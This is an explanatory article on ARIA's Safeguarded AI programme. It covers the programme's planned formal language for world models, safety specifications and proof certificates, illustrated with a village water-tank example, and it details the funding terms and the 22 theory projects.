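# The ARIA Safeguarded AI programme's shared formal modelling language

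## What is the Safeguarded AI programme, and what is the language for?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky and speculative research. It began in 2024 with the aim of using AI systems where mistakes have serious consequences, such as on an electricity grid, with a mathematical guarantee about how likely the systems are to do harm. Such a guarantee requires an exact description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and what counts as harm, and a proof based on that description. In its first call for proposals under the programme, ARIA therefore asked for the mathematical foundations of a shared language in which both people and AI systems could write these descriptions and proofs.

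ARIA, created by Act of Parliament and inspired by DARPA, the American defence research agency, opened in 2023 with funding from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Lewin (2025) in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*. Safeguarded AI was the idea of David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He was its Programme Director until early 2026, when he handed over to Nora Ammann, as ARIA (2026) reported that April. As of November 2026, ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, listed him as Technical Advisor. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gave the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date.

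### Proofs in place of tests

*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis (Dalrymple, 2024), starts from a criticism of how AI companies check their models. In an evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of prompts, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. If the rate is low enough, the company releases the model. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, and the company releases the model if they fail. Dalrymple granted that both methods bring some benefit, but argued that passing these tests gives very little confidence that a model is safe, because users will send prompts that nobody tried and build the model into larger programs that nobody tested.

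He wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of events taking an unsafe course is at most some stated figure. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only finitely many cases, but a proof can if someone first describes the family and the course of events exactly.

DARPA's HACMS programme was a partial precedent. It used formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended, to produce a quadcopter that TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) called unhackable. Dalrymple, who drew the comparison himself, cautioned that such proofs rest on assumptions about what an attacker can do to the physical machine. HACMS also dealt with software, which is already written in a language with more or less definite rules. A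 power grid or an epidemic has no such ready-made description, so somebody has to write one before anything can be proved about it.

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections he expected from sceptics. The first was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The programme was to answer this with a modelling tool that experts on grids or epidemics could use without being mathematicians, and the language belongs to this part of the programme. The second objection was that, even with a specification, an AI system trained to provably meet it would be too expensive to compete. In response, researchers would use simulation to train a controller for some complex system that outperformed uncertified controllers and had proven bounds. The third was that businesses would still adopt mainstream AI even if the costs could be overcome. To counter this, an organisation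 would have to run such a system in production. By the end, Dalrymple wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

The larger hope was that leading AI developers and states would agree to pursue guarantees of this kind together. In Dalrymple's game-theoretic model, they would have a rational motive to do so if researchers came to agree that such guarantees were feasible within about 15 years and would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He acknowledged that this result depends on his modelling assumptions. The mathematics of the language does not rely on it.

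### World model, specification, certificate

The design comes from a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, which share three components. A *world model* is a formal description of a system and its surroundings that defines which behaviours are possible and, where known, how likely they are. A *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm. The third component is a verifier, which checks a *proof certificate*. The certificate shows that the system meets its specification in the given world model, and it takes little computation to check.

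Checking a proof can take much less work than finding one. Similarly, a hard sudoku may take an afternoon to solve, but a finished grid takes a minute to check, no matter who filled it in. Dalrymple wanted to let a powerful AI system that nobody fully understands or trusts search for safety proofs, as long as its output is checked by a program simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand.

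In an invented example, a village keeps its water in a roofed tank 200 centimetres deep. A pump raises the level by 1 centimetre a minute while it runs, and an open drain valve lowers it by 2 centimetres a minute. A small neural network continuously receives the water level and controls the pump and the valve. It must not let the tank overflow.

The world model contains those facts, along with possible equipment failures and the villagers' water use. On any given day, the pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to stop when commanded, and the valve independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking shut. The villagers draw between 0 and 1 centimetre of water a minute, but nobody knows enough about their habits to assign probabilities to those amounts.

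The specification requires the probability of an overflow to be at most one in a million on any day that starts with the water at or below 180 centimetres, regardless of how much the villagers draw.

A certificate for this could start with the claim that at every level from 180 centimetres up, the network signals the pump to switch off and the valve to open. The level stops rising if either device responds, because no water comes in with the pump off, and more water leaves through the open valve than the pump can add. Villagers drawing water can only lower the level, so the worst case is that they draw none. An overflow therefore requires both devices to fail on the same day, and the chance of that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. These steps need only school arithmetic, except the first, which covers a neural network's output at infinitely many water levels. For that step, the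 certificate might divide the range from 180 to 200 centimetres into a few hundred thin slices and record, for each slice, bounds on the network's output that a simple program can recompute.

Now suppose the pump's switch and the valve share a fuse. They can then fail together, and an overflow could be up to a thousand times more likely than the specification allows. The checker will still accept the certificate, because the proof is correct for the modelled tank, whose devices fail independently, but the real tank doesn't match that model. Any guarantee of this kind depends on the model being accurate, which is the design's weakest point. To address this, Dalrymple proposed having teams of people audit the models, and having software compare incoming data with the model after deployment and flag anomalies.

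### The workflow as planned in 2024

Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper" because AI systems would have to pass through it before acting in the world. Adapted versions of existing frontier models (the most capable general AI systems at the time) would do most of the work.

People and AI systems begin by building the world model together. The AI systems might extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take equations from scientific papers, or propose corrections where the data are inconsistent. Human experts supervise and audit this work. In the example of the village's tank, this would be the stage to ask about the fuse.

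The specification comes next. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that opened the theory work that April, said that many stakeholders, not the operator alone, should deliberate together on the specification and be able to revise it as needs change. In the tank example, somebody has to choose the one-in-a-million figure, and the villagers who live downhill may have views on it.

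Developers then train the controller. In the 2024 plan, they would fine-tune, prune or distil a powerful model into a network whose behaviour is easier to prove things about. A second adapted model searches for the proof. If the attempt fails, the checking software returns a counterexample or an informative error message. For the tank, a counterexample could be a water level of 186.3 centimetres at which the network leaves the pump running. The developers can then use that case in further training.

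Only a controller with a checked certificate goes into service. Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller to take over whenever the main controller's guarantee failed. The backup would perform worse but be safe in a wider range of situations.

### Why everything rests on the language

Each stage of this workflow reads or writes the same kind of document. The modellers write descriptions of the world, and the stakeholders' decision must be expressed as a formula about those descriptions. The proof search needs both, and the checker needs all of it in an unambiguous form.

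Dalrymple argued that the model has to come before the specification. Some properties of an AI system concern only its inputs and outputs. For example, an engineer can state "When the sensor reads above 180, order the pump off" without mentioning water. But "The tank does not overflow" concerns the water itself, and it has no exact meaning until someone has described how water, pump, valve and villagers interact. In his view, physical safety properties are always of this second kind, so specifying them requires a mathematical model of the surroundings. People have to audit that model, since everything else takes it as ground truth. The language therefore has to be exact enough for a proof checker, which plain English is not, and readable for people, which thousands of pages of logical formulas would not be.

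An exact language needs both a syntax and a formal semantics. The *syntax* is the set of rules for writing expressions, and the *formal semantics* fixes the mathematical object that each expression stands for. Syntactically, a line such as "rate of change of level = inflow − outflow" is a permitted string of symbols. Its semantics might be the set of all curves that the water level could follow over time. If a person and an AI system share only the syntax, they can exchange files and still mean different things by them. The semantics also determines what a proof is about, so the bound of one in a million is a fact about those curves and their probabilities. In its call, ARIA asked for both syntax and semantics, covering world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. It also asked for data structures that support version control, so that a small change to a model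 would need only a small change to the proofs about it.

Dalrymple wanted what he called a meta-ontology, a framework in which others can describe what kinds of things exist and how they relate, as they need to, rather than a catalogue of everything in the world. Early AI researchers had tried to write such descriptions by hand with little success, and Dalrymple concluded that such lists have no end. Differential equations are an older example of a framework like this, since they contain no concept of a tank or a planet but people have used them to describe both. The new framework was to be a common generalisation of many such formalisms, and ARIA set a long list of requirements for it.

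ARIA suggested that "in the best case" the new language might do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's relational model had done for definite records. Codd's model, proposed in 1970, treats stored data as tables with an exact mathematical meaning, and the database language SQL grew out of it. At its most ambitious, ARIA's framework would hold one connected model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. ARIA stated these hopes before anyone had received money for the work. The same document said that most of the programme's thesis depended on whether the theory gained traction, and ARIA gave this as its reason for funding the theory first. If the mathematics did not work out, ARIA would learn so before paying for software built on it.

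### The technical areas

ARIA divides the programme into technical areas (TAs). TA1.1, the theory track, funds the mathematics of the language, which ARIA originally planned to set out in one dissertation-length reference definition. TA1.2 covers the software infrastructure that stores models and specifications, tracks their versions and checks proofs. TA1.3 covers human-AI interaction, including the tools people use to write, inspect and correct models and specifications alongside AI systems. TA1.4, sociotechnical integration, brings in social scientists to work out how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable and hold the resulting systems to account.

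TA2 means different things in documents from different years. In 2024 it stood for machine learning (the adapted AI models of the workflow), and TA3 stood for applications. ARIA dropped the machine-learning area in late 2025 because frontier models were improving faster than the programme had expected, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 renumbered the remaining areas, and TA1 is now "Tooling" while TA2 is "Applications", with a first focus on cybersecurity. The four parts of TA1 kept their numbers.

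## What must the language be able to express?

ARIA listed its requirements for the language in the April 2024 call. It did not expect any applicant to meet the whole list, or even to know all the mathematics on it. It asked applicants to choose one problem that the final language would plausibly have to solve, and to define success by criteria exact enough for a proof assistant such as Lean, which is software for writing proofs that a small trusted program then checks.

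ARIA used "should" for only three requirements: world models should combine several kinds of uncertainty, they should be composable, and the language should support version control. It described almost everything else as something the language "could" do.

### Kinds of system

ARIA wanted the language to represent "many, if not all" of about 20 kinds of model. The village's water tank, with a few additions, illustrates the main families.

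A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, as in "rate of change of level = inflow − outflow". Ordinary differential equations describe how quantities change over time alone. Partial differential equations also describe how they vary through space, which an engineer needs to model the pressure along a pipe. Stochastic differential equations add random disturbances.

A Markov process moves between states at random, with odds that depend only on the present state. For example, a working pump might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking by tomorrow, whatever its history. Markov decision processes add a decision-maker, and games add several. Between the founding thesis and the call, ARIA added to this family problems in which several agents each see only part of the situation.

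In a Petri net, tokens move between places when events fire. In a model of pump repairs, one place could hold a token for each broken pump and another a token for each free mechanic. The event "repair starts" fires only when each place holds at least one token, and it removes one from each. ARIA had in mind using Petri nets to model delays in business processes.

Hybrid systems mix smooth change with sudden switches. The tank is one, because its level rises and falls continuously while its valve opens or shuts suddenly. Finally, probabilistic programs make random draws, so each run produces one possible history. ARIA counted large language models among them because they draw one piece of text after another.

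### Three kinds of uncertainty

Probability covers unknowns with known odds, such as the pump's 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to stop, while nondeterminism covers those without odds, such as how much water the villagers draw. Partiality means the model gives no outcome in some cases. If the network's software hangs on one day in 10,000 and the model does not describe what follows, the probabilities of the outcomes it does describe add up to 0.9999 instead of 1.

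Dalrymple objected to the simpler option of dropping nondeterminism and spreading probability evenly over whatever is unknown, because many sets of possibilities have no natural meaning for "evenly". Suppose the villagers draw between 0.5 and 1 centimetre a minute. If every rate is equally likely, the chance that they draw more than 0.75 is a half. But nothing known about the villagers favours that assumption over treating every time taken to draw a centimetre, from one minute to two, as equally likely, which makes the chance a third.

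ARIA wanted a world model to represent a class of probabilistic models, an idea it credited to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. Wing (2020) had argued that work on trustworthy AI must turn from deterministic systems to probabilistic ones. Under ARIA's proposal, a system counts as correct only if the probability of harm stays below the agreed limit in every model of the class. ARIA suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a baseline. It was still an open question how to combine probability, nondeterminism and partiality in one convenient theory.

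### Joining models and comparing them

ARIA asked for three ways of building larger models from smaller ones. A model can switch between modes, each with its own rules. The village might have a normal regime and a drought regime with stricter limits on water use, and the change between them could be random or simply unpredictable. Models can also run side by side and share an interface. A model of the tank and a model of the village's electricity supply both include the power that the pump consumes, and that figure must be the same in both at every moment. In input-output composition, the behaviour of one system sets the parameters of another. Dalrymple's example in the founding thesis was a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid.

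The models to be joined might be of different kinds, a condition that ARIA marked as critical. Joining two differential equations is routine, but joining the Petri net of repairs to the equation for the water requires somebody to define how the arrival of a token changes a flow. Joining the models also doesn't combine the proofs about them. At a workshop in December 2023, participants asked whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could yield a proof for the whole, and Dalrymple added this to the programme's open questions.

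People often have several models of one system, so the language could also support proofs about how those models relate. The strictest relation is exact simulation, in which one model can match every step of another. Suppose one model of the tank tracks every household's tap and another tracks only the total draw. If both allow the same totals, each can match every change of water level in the other. This two-way matching is called bisimulation, and it means that a proof about the level in the simpler model also holds in the detailed one.

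Coarse-graining is looser. A modeller might replace the exact water level with low, middle and high bands. The coarse model must allow every behaviour that the fine model allows, and it may allow others. If the water never overflows in the coarse model, it never overflows in the fine one either. But the coarse model may give a false alarm, because it can allow an overflow that the fine model rules out.

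In an approximation, the two models differ by at most a stated distance. ARIA suggested using the Hausdorff-Kantorovich distance. Its Kantorovich part measures the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where effort is the probability moved times the distance it moves. If one model puts the water at 100 centimetres for certain and another gives even odds of 100 and 104, half of the probability has to move 4 centimetres, so the distance is 2 centimetres. The Hausdorff part extends this to sets of distributions by taking the largest distance from any distribution in either set to the nearest distribution in the other. *Ambiguity Tube MPC* (Wu, Villanueva and Houska, 2022) defines this distance exactly, under the name Hausdorff-Wasserstein.

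A safety proof for one model may not hold for another, even when the distance between them is small. If one model predicts a peak of 199 centimetres and the other predicts 201, only the higher peak may be over the rim of the tank. A proof that relies on an approximation therefore needs a margin large enough to cover the difference between the models.

### The form of a claim

ARIA was most exact about the claims that a certificate could prove. These were to be "disjunctions of conjunctions of linear inequalities between probabilities" that hold for every case in some family. Each probability is the probability that a predicate is true at a particular time. A predicate is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the level is at least 50 centimetres". A linear inequality compares sums of these probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. A conjunction joins inequalities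 with "and", and a disjunction joins the resulting groups with "or".

Suppose the villagers want a reliable supply as well as protection from floods, and the network can sound an alarm. A claim of this form about the tank might read:

> For every starting level from 0 to 180 centimetres, and every pattern of withdrawals the model allows, either
>
> P(overflow by the end of the day) ≤ 0.000001 and P(level ≥ 50 at noon) ≥ 0.99,
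>
> or
>
> P(overflow by the end of the day) ≤ 0.000001 and P(alarm on at 6 a.m.) ≥ 0.99.

The "or" is necessary because no controller can guarantee the supply. If the tank starts the day empty and the villagers draw water as fast as the pump adds it, the level never reaches 50 centimetres, and the network can only warn them. The limit on overflow applies either way.

Linear inequalities can also express conditional statements. "If the water is above 190 centimetres at noon, the chance of an overflow by the end of the day is at most 1 in 1,000" becomes P(above 190 at noon and overflow by the end of the day) ≤ 0.001 × P(above 190 at noon). The founding thesis used conditional bounds like this one. Linear inequalities cannot express that the pump and the valve fail independently, because that requires multiplying one unknown probability by another. The tank's safety proof depends on that independence,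 but the world model can supply it, so the claim needs only the resulting number.

ARIA mentioned "ambiguity tubes" as a possible tool for such claims. Wu and colleagues developed them for controllers that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead. Their method carries a set of probability distributions forward one time step at a time. It covers both ordinary probabilistic control, where the set has one member, and worst-case control, where the set contains all distributions over a bounded range. However, it assumes that time moves in discrete steps and that finitely many numbers within fixed bounds describe the state, which excludes much of what ARIA wanted to model.

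Dalrymple had also wanted specifications about what would have happened otherwise. In his example, the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. To evaluate this for the tank, one would run the same day twice in the model, with the same equipment failures and withdrawals, once with the network in control and once with it doing nothing. A day counts against the network only if the tank overflows when the network is in control but not when it does nothing. Dalrymple expected such comparisons to need an extended specification language, and ARIA did not list them among the requirements in the call.

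### Certificates, neural networks and version control

The language could support at least two kinds of proof certificate, with room to add others. ARIA's examples included proof logs from automated logic solvers and trees that split a problem into smaller cases, as the tank's certificate divided the water levels into slices. ARIA also suggested using neural networks as certificates.

A controller could be a neural network with about 10⁸ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At four bytes each, these take up 400 megabytes. Dalrymple saw no difficulty in giving such a network a mathematical meaning, since it is just a continuous function. It is harder to store the network efficiently without turning it into a black box. Many networks are piecewise affine, which means that they follow a simple linear formula in each region of their inputs. A proof can use those formulas only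 if the language keeps them accessible. ARIA also wanted the language to represent controllers that switch between networks, or that search through possible moves and backtrack as a chess program does.

Version control was meant to ensure that a small change to a model requires only a little rechecking. If the village buys a stronger pump that raises the level by 1.5 centimetres a minute instead of 1, the part of the certificate about the network's commands still holds. Only the comparison of the pump with the valve needs rechecking, and it still succeeds because the valve lowers the level by 2 centimetres a minute. But no language can guarantee this for every change. For example, adding the shared fuse to the tank's model takes a single line but invalidates the safety proof.

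### Short descriptions before fast computation

In the call, ARIA said it was more concerned with description length than with computational complexity. A short description can cover a system with too many states for any computer to go through one by one. For example, "a hundred pumps, each either running or stopped" describes a system with 2¹⁰⁰ possible joint states, or about 10³⁰.

ARIA did not state its reason, but the planned workflow suggests one. The length of the world model matters a great deal because people have to audit it, but they don't have to follow the AI systems' search for proofs.

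This preference leaves the TA1.2 developers to make storage and checking fast, and the AI systems to find proofs even where no general method exists. For many hybrid systems, for example, mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can always decide whether the system will reach an unsafe state. The theorists still had to consider computational demands, because ARIA also asked them for "computationally practicable" representations and for certificates that a computer can check efficiently.

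The requirements also become vague on description length. The kinds of system on ARIA's list have standard definitions, as do simulation, the distance between models and the form of a claim. A mathematician can prove whether a proposed language covers them. But ordinary set theory and Lean can already define all of these things, so coverage alone does not justify a new language. The case for one depends on shorter descriptions, easier joining of unlike models, and models that a grid engineer can read. ARIA set no measurable target for any of these. It thought it might later measure the length of descriptions on test problems, but called such metrics "speculative at this stage".

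### The comparison with Codd

ARIA's hope of matching Codd's relational model rests on a similar preference for description over computation. When *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) proposed that model, programs that used a database depended on how it arranged the data. Codd's example was a database of parts, projects and the quantity of each part committed to each project. The designer could file projects under parts, file parts under projects, or choose one of three other arrangements. A program that listed the parts used in a given project, if written for one of these five arrangements, would fail on at least three of the other four.

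Codd separated the meaning of the data from their arrangement in the machine. In his model, the data form relations, which are sets of rows whose order does not matter. Users describe the rows they want, and the system works out how to find them. Codd wrote that the universality of such a query language lies in its "descriptive ability (not its computing ability)". He did not discuss implementations, and he called the efficient translation of users' requests a challenging design problem. Researchers at IBM and at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of the 1970s on that problem before relational databases became commercial products.

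This history supports ARIA's division of labour and shows that a theory can be valuable before anyone knows how to make it run fast. If a world model has a meaning independent of the software, the TA1.2 developers can change how they store it or speed up the checker without altering what any proof is about.

Codd's relational model is weaker evidence that ARIA's theorists would succeed. Codd needed one simple structure, and he noted that every relation in a practical database is finite at any given moment, so a computer can answer a query by going through the rows, however slowly. ARIA needed a structure to cover about 20 kinds of model, many with infinitely many states, which a computer cannot check one by one. Codd's paper also contained the relational model itself, whereas ARIA's call only described what a comparable model should do.

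### The aim as restated in 2026

In May 2026, Ammann repeated the comparison with Codd, but now expected AI agents to be the heaviest users of the language. She kept Dalrymple's aim of a "meta-ontology" that could host many modelling languages, and argued that committing to any one existing language would limit the applications too early.

The founding thesis and hers both call for a framework that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, which correspond to probability and nondeterminism respectively. Both theses also allow systems with infinitely many states, including systems whose state takes infinitely many numbers to describe. Their only restriction on the state space, the set of possible states, is that it must be σ-compact.

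A space is σ-compact if it is a countable union of compact spaces, meaning that a list of compact pieces together covers it. On a number line, a set is compact if it stays within finite bounds and includes its own edges. The tank's possible levels, from 0 to 200 centimetres, form a compact set. The whole number line has no bounds, so it is not compact, but it is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on together cover it.

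The σ-compactness condition is more restrictive for systems whose state takes infinitely many numbers to describe. For example, the state of a pipe might be the temperature at every point along it. If the distance between two temperature profiles is the largest gap between them, the space of all continuous profiles is not σ-compact. It becomes σ-compact if the modeller admits only profiles with some limit, however high, on how steeply the temperature changes. Partial differential equations therefore fit the framework only if the modeller chooses the state space carefully.

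Dalrymple envisaged proofs that use induction and case analysis to reduce a claim about an unbounded space to finitely many claims about compact ones, which numerical certificates could then settle. He was much less exact about the rules by which a system changes. He wanted "dynamics" to include any rule for deducing information about some observable quantities from information about others. It is hard to test whether a language meets this requirement until somebody defines what counts as information.

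The main change by 2026 was a firmer commitment to category theory, the study of objects and the arrows between them. ARIA had welcomed it in 2024 while remaining open to other approaches, but Ammann made it the programme's bet. She pointed out that Petri nets, electronic circuits and hybrid systems are all diagrams of objects related by rules, and argued that one framework could therefore represent them all. She also treated as central both counterfactual comparisons and temporal logic, which expresses claims about the order and timing of events. In the 2024 call, ARIA had said that the language "may" support a richer temporal logic. Ammann did not mention partiality or a size for neural networks when describing the theory, but she referred readers to the call for further detail. As of May 2026, she still described defining the language as one of the programme's aims.

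## Who was funded, and on what terms?

ARIA opened its call for the theory track on 11 April 2024 and gave applicants until 28 May. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It eventually listed 22 projects, ranging from an Oxford group of nine to two independent researchers working alone.

### What ARIA asked for and what it paid

ARIA wanted each project to solve one problem that was "plausibly critical" to the language, even if nobody had yet written a plan for the whole language. For instance, a team could study how to join Petri nets to differential equations without knowing whether the final language would use its method. ARIA excluded most software development, and it was unlikely to fund approaches that fit badly with probabilistic or causal modelling.

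One applicant asked what ARIA meant by "formal criteria" for success. ARIA replied that applicants should state the theorems they hoped to prove, of the kind that would be a paper's main result. An applicant working on joining models, for example, might propose a theorem about when safety proofs for two parts yield a proof for the whole. Applicants did not need a method for finding proofs, because ARIA expected AI systems to find them later.

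In its guidelines for applicants, *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024), ARIA limited proposals to four pages and promised to cover all of a project's costs. Applicants had to say what they would work on if ARIA turned them down, which helped ARIA avoid paying for research that would have happened anyway. Those outside the UK also had to explain how their work would benefit the programme in the UK. Dalrymple largely decided which proposals to fund, but he took advice from expert reviewers and had to justify his recommendations inside ARIA. He was to judge the portfolio as a whole, so a proposal could be weak on some criteria if it was outstanding on others.

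ARIA's spending records suggest that the theory track cost more than the call had allowed for. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September 2024 lists 21 distinct grants under Safeguarded AI, all but one for 12 months. They range from £51,560 for an independent researcher to £682,304 for a 24-month grant to Oxford. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for the following quarter adds a grant to University College London, bringing the total to about £5.5 million.

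These records name only the programme, so the link to the theory track is an inference. It is fairly safe because all the named recipients except Ashgro Inc match the list of theory projects, and ARIA's *Reporting and policies* dates the programme's first awards to the same quarter. The total is still about £4.8 million without Ashgro's grant and half of the 24-month Oxford grant. The true figure could be higher because two organisations on the project list, ALTER and Hashberg, do not appear among the recipients.

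### Turning separate projects into one language

Solving a set of plausibly critical problems would not necessarily produce a shared language, because two teams could each prove what they promised and still use incompatible definitions. ARIA therefore required its theory Creators to meet every quarter and spend substantial time on how their work might connect. They could adjust their definitions so that one team's results fed into another's, or so that two teams offered rival solutions to the same problem. A team that wanted to change its problem had to discuss the change with Dalrymple, and probably with other Creators too.

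ARIA also planned to judge teams by how much they collaborated. Twice a year, it would confidentially survey all the programme's Creators about whether each theory team was using other theory teams' results, whether those teams were using its results, and how collaborative its peers found it. ARIA would also consider whether people outside the programme were excited about each team's work.

ARIA described these measures as an attempt to approximate each team's Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this quantity in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Imagine that the teams join the programme one at a time. Each team gets credit for the amount by which the programme's value rises when it joins. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order of joining:

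> φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

n is the number of teams, and the sum runs over all n! orders. P is the set of teams that come before team i in a given order, and v(P) is the value those teams would achieve alone.

Suppose there are three teams. Team A works out how to express uncertainty, while teams B and C independently find equally good ways of joining models. A language with both parts is worth £6 million, and either part alone is worth nothing. The teams can join in six possible orders. Team A completes the language in the four orders where B or C joins before it, so its Shapley value is 4/6 of £6 million, or £4 million. Team B completes the language only in the order A, B, C, so it gets £1 million. Team C also gets £1 million, by the same reasoning.

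By this measure, a result that is worthless on its own earns credit only if it combines with other teams' results, and teams that duplicate each other share the credit. ARIA applied the measure to the *expected* value of the theory track, which gives rival approaches a larger share of the credit. If B's and C's methods each had an independent one-in-two chance of working, the expected value of the language would fall to £4.5 million, but B and C would still get £1 million each. Each one's share would rise from 1/6 to 2/9 because each is now a backup in case the other fails.

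Nobody could calculate the real figures, because 22 teams can form about 4.2 million possible groups and someone would have to estimate what each would have achieved. The survey instead uses things that colleagues can observe, but it favours results that are used within months, and the mathematics of a new language may take longer. Because the survey is confidential, outsiders also cannot check whether the measures worked.

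ARIA's list of projects, as of November 2025, places four people on two projects each: Alessandro Abate, Matteo Capucci, Mirco Giacobbe and Owen Lynch. Lynch, for example, is on both the Oxford team working on probability and the Topos Research UK team working on joining models. Sharing staff makes it easier for teams to match their definitions, but does not prove that they did.

### Open licences

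ARIA required every theory team to let others reuse its work. Papers and other written results carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows anyone to copy and adapt them if they credit the source. Users of the software can choose between the MIT and Apache 2 licences. A team that patents something must pledge not to use the patent aggressively against others.

ARIA offered the choice of software licences to make the code compatible with more of the other licences in use. For instance, a program under version 2 of the GNU General Public License can include MIT code but not Apache 2 code. ARIA also hoped that a community would form around the modelling tools and use them outside the programme, in fields such as climate modelling, insurance and macroeconomics. Within the programme, the terms let teams build on each other's results without negotiating for permission.

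### The 22 projects

The table gives the titles and statuses on ARIA's web page as of 8 August 2026. The aims summarise the fuller descriptions that ARIA had online in November 2025. ARIA did not assign projects to requirements, so the fourth column gives the requirement from the 2024 call that best matches each project.

| Project | Lead and institution | Aim | Requirement served | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
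| Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams for Categories of Probabilistic Processes | Fabio Zanasi, University College London | Find complete rules for reasoning with diagrams of random processes | Joining models | Closed |
| Philosophical Applied Category Theory | David Corfield, independent | Develop concepts for the wider programme | No single one | Active |
| Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | David Jaz Myers, Topos Research UK | Help experts and software build models together that people can audit | Joining models | Active |
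| Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics | Filippo Bonchi, University of Pisa | Measure how far apart the behaviours of systems are | Comparing models | Active |
| Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Matteo Capucci, independent | Classify and connect the logics people use for complex systems | Specifications | Active |
| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) | Translate category theory faithfully into code | Joining models | Closed |
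| Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI | Sam Staton, University of Oxford | Model imprecise probabilities and random change, with version control | Combining uncertainties; version control | Active |
| Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets | Amar Hadzihasanovic, Tallinn University of Technology | Describe Petri nets whose places and events change with the system's mode | Kinds of system; joining models | Active |
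| String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic | Pawel Sobocinski, Tallinn University of Technology | Create graphical languages for specifying probabilistic systems | Specifications | Active |
| Profunctors | Nicola Gambino, University of Manchester | Study profunctors, which generalise relations to categories | Formal semantics | Active |
| SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs | Alessandro Abate, University of Oxford | Certify AI agents without relying on a single model or a fixed specification | Certificates | Active |
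| ULTIMATE | Radu Calinescu, University of York | Define and verify models that mix chance and nondeterminism | Combining uncertainties | Active |
| Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML | Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Robert Atkey, Strathclyde | Connect specifications of machine-learning components with those of physical systems | Specifications | Active |
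| Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes | Nobuko Yoshida, University of Oxford | Ensure that communicating components follow a protocol under uncertainty | Joining models | Closed |
| Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems | Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell University | Extend a logic for programs to random choices and simultaneous processes | Joining models | Closed |
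| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham | Create certificates for claims about the timing of events in random systems | Certificates | Active |
| Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg Ltd | Use methods from quantum simulation to analyse neural networks and hybrid systems | Neural networks | Closed |
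| Modal Types for Quantitative Analysis of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard, University of Kent | Enforce cost limits on machine-learning models through automatic checks of code | Specifications | Active |
| Safety: Core Representation Underlying Safeguarded AI | Ohad Kammar, University of Edinburgh | Build a core language for random processes that can contain other formalisms | Formal semantics; version control | Closed |
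| Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Vanessa Kosoy, Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Develop a theory of learning from hypotheses that describe the world only in part | Combining uncertainties | Closed |
| Event Structures as World Models | Alex Kavvos, University of Bristol | Create logics for systems that change state, with evidence for the changes | Certificates | Active |
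| A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models | Fernando Rosas, University of Sussex | Find the level of detail that keeps a model accurate but cheap to run | Comparing models | Active |

ARIA marked 15 projects active and seven closed, without giving reasons for the closures. A closed project did not necessarily fail. The change of Programme Director does not seem to have caused the closures, since ARIA said at the time that contracts, funding and objectives for TA1 Creators would stay the same. By 18 November 2026, ARIA had archived the theory call and was inviting new proposals only for cybersecurity.

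Kavvos's project at Bristol was titled "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models" in November 2025 but had a new title by June 2026. Kripke semantics gives meaning to statements about what must or may happen by listing a system's possible states and the moves between them. An event structure instead lists events, along with which must happen before others and which rule each other out. The new title suggests a shift from states to events, but the aim in the table comes from the description under the old title.

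### The balance of the portfolio

The first ten projects in the table rely mainly on category theory, and the next eight work mainly on verification. The last four concern the foundations of probability, learning, logic and the right level of detail for a model. The groups overlap. Silva's verification project, for example, also uses string diagrams, drawings of boxes and wires with an exact mathematical meaning.

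In August 2026, eight of the ten category-theory projects, five of the eight verification projects and two of the other four were still active. Category theory's share of the portfolio had therefore risen from a little under half to a little over half. This fits the bet on category theory that Ammann described in May 2026, but seven closures are too few to infer a policy from.

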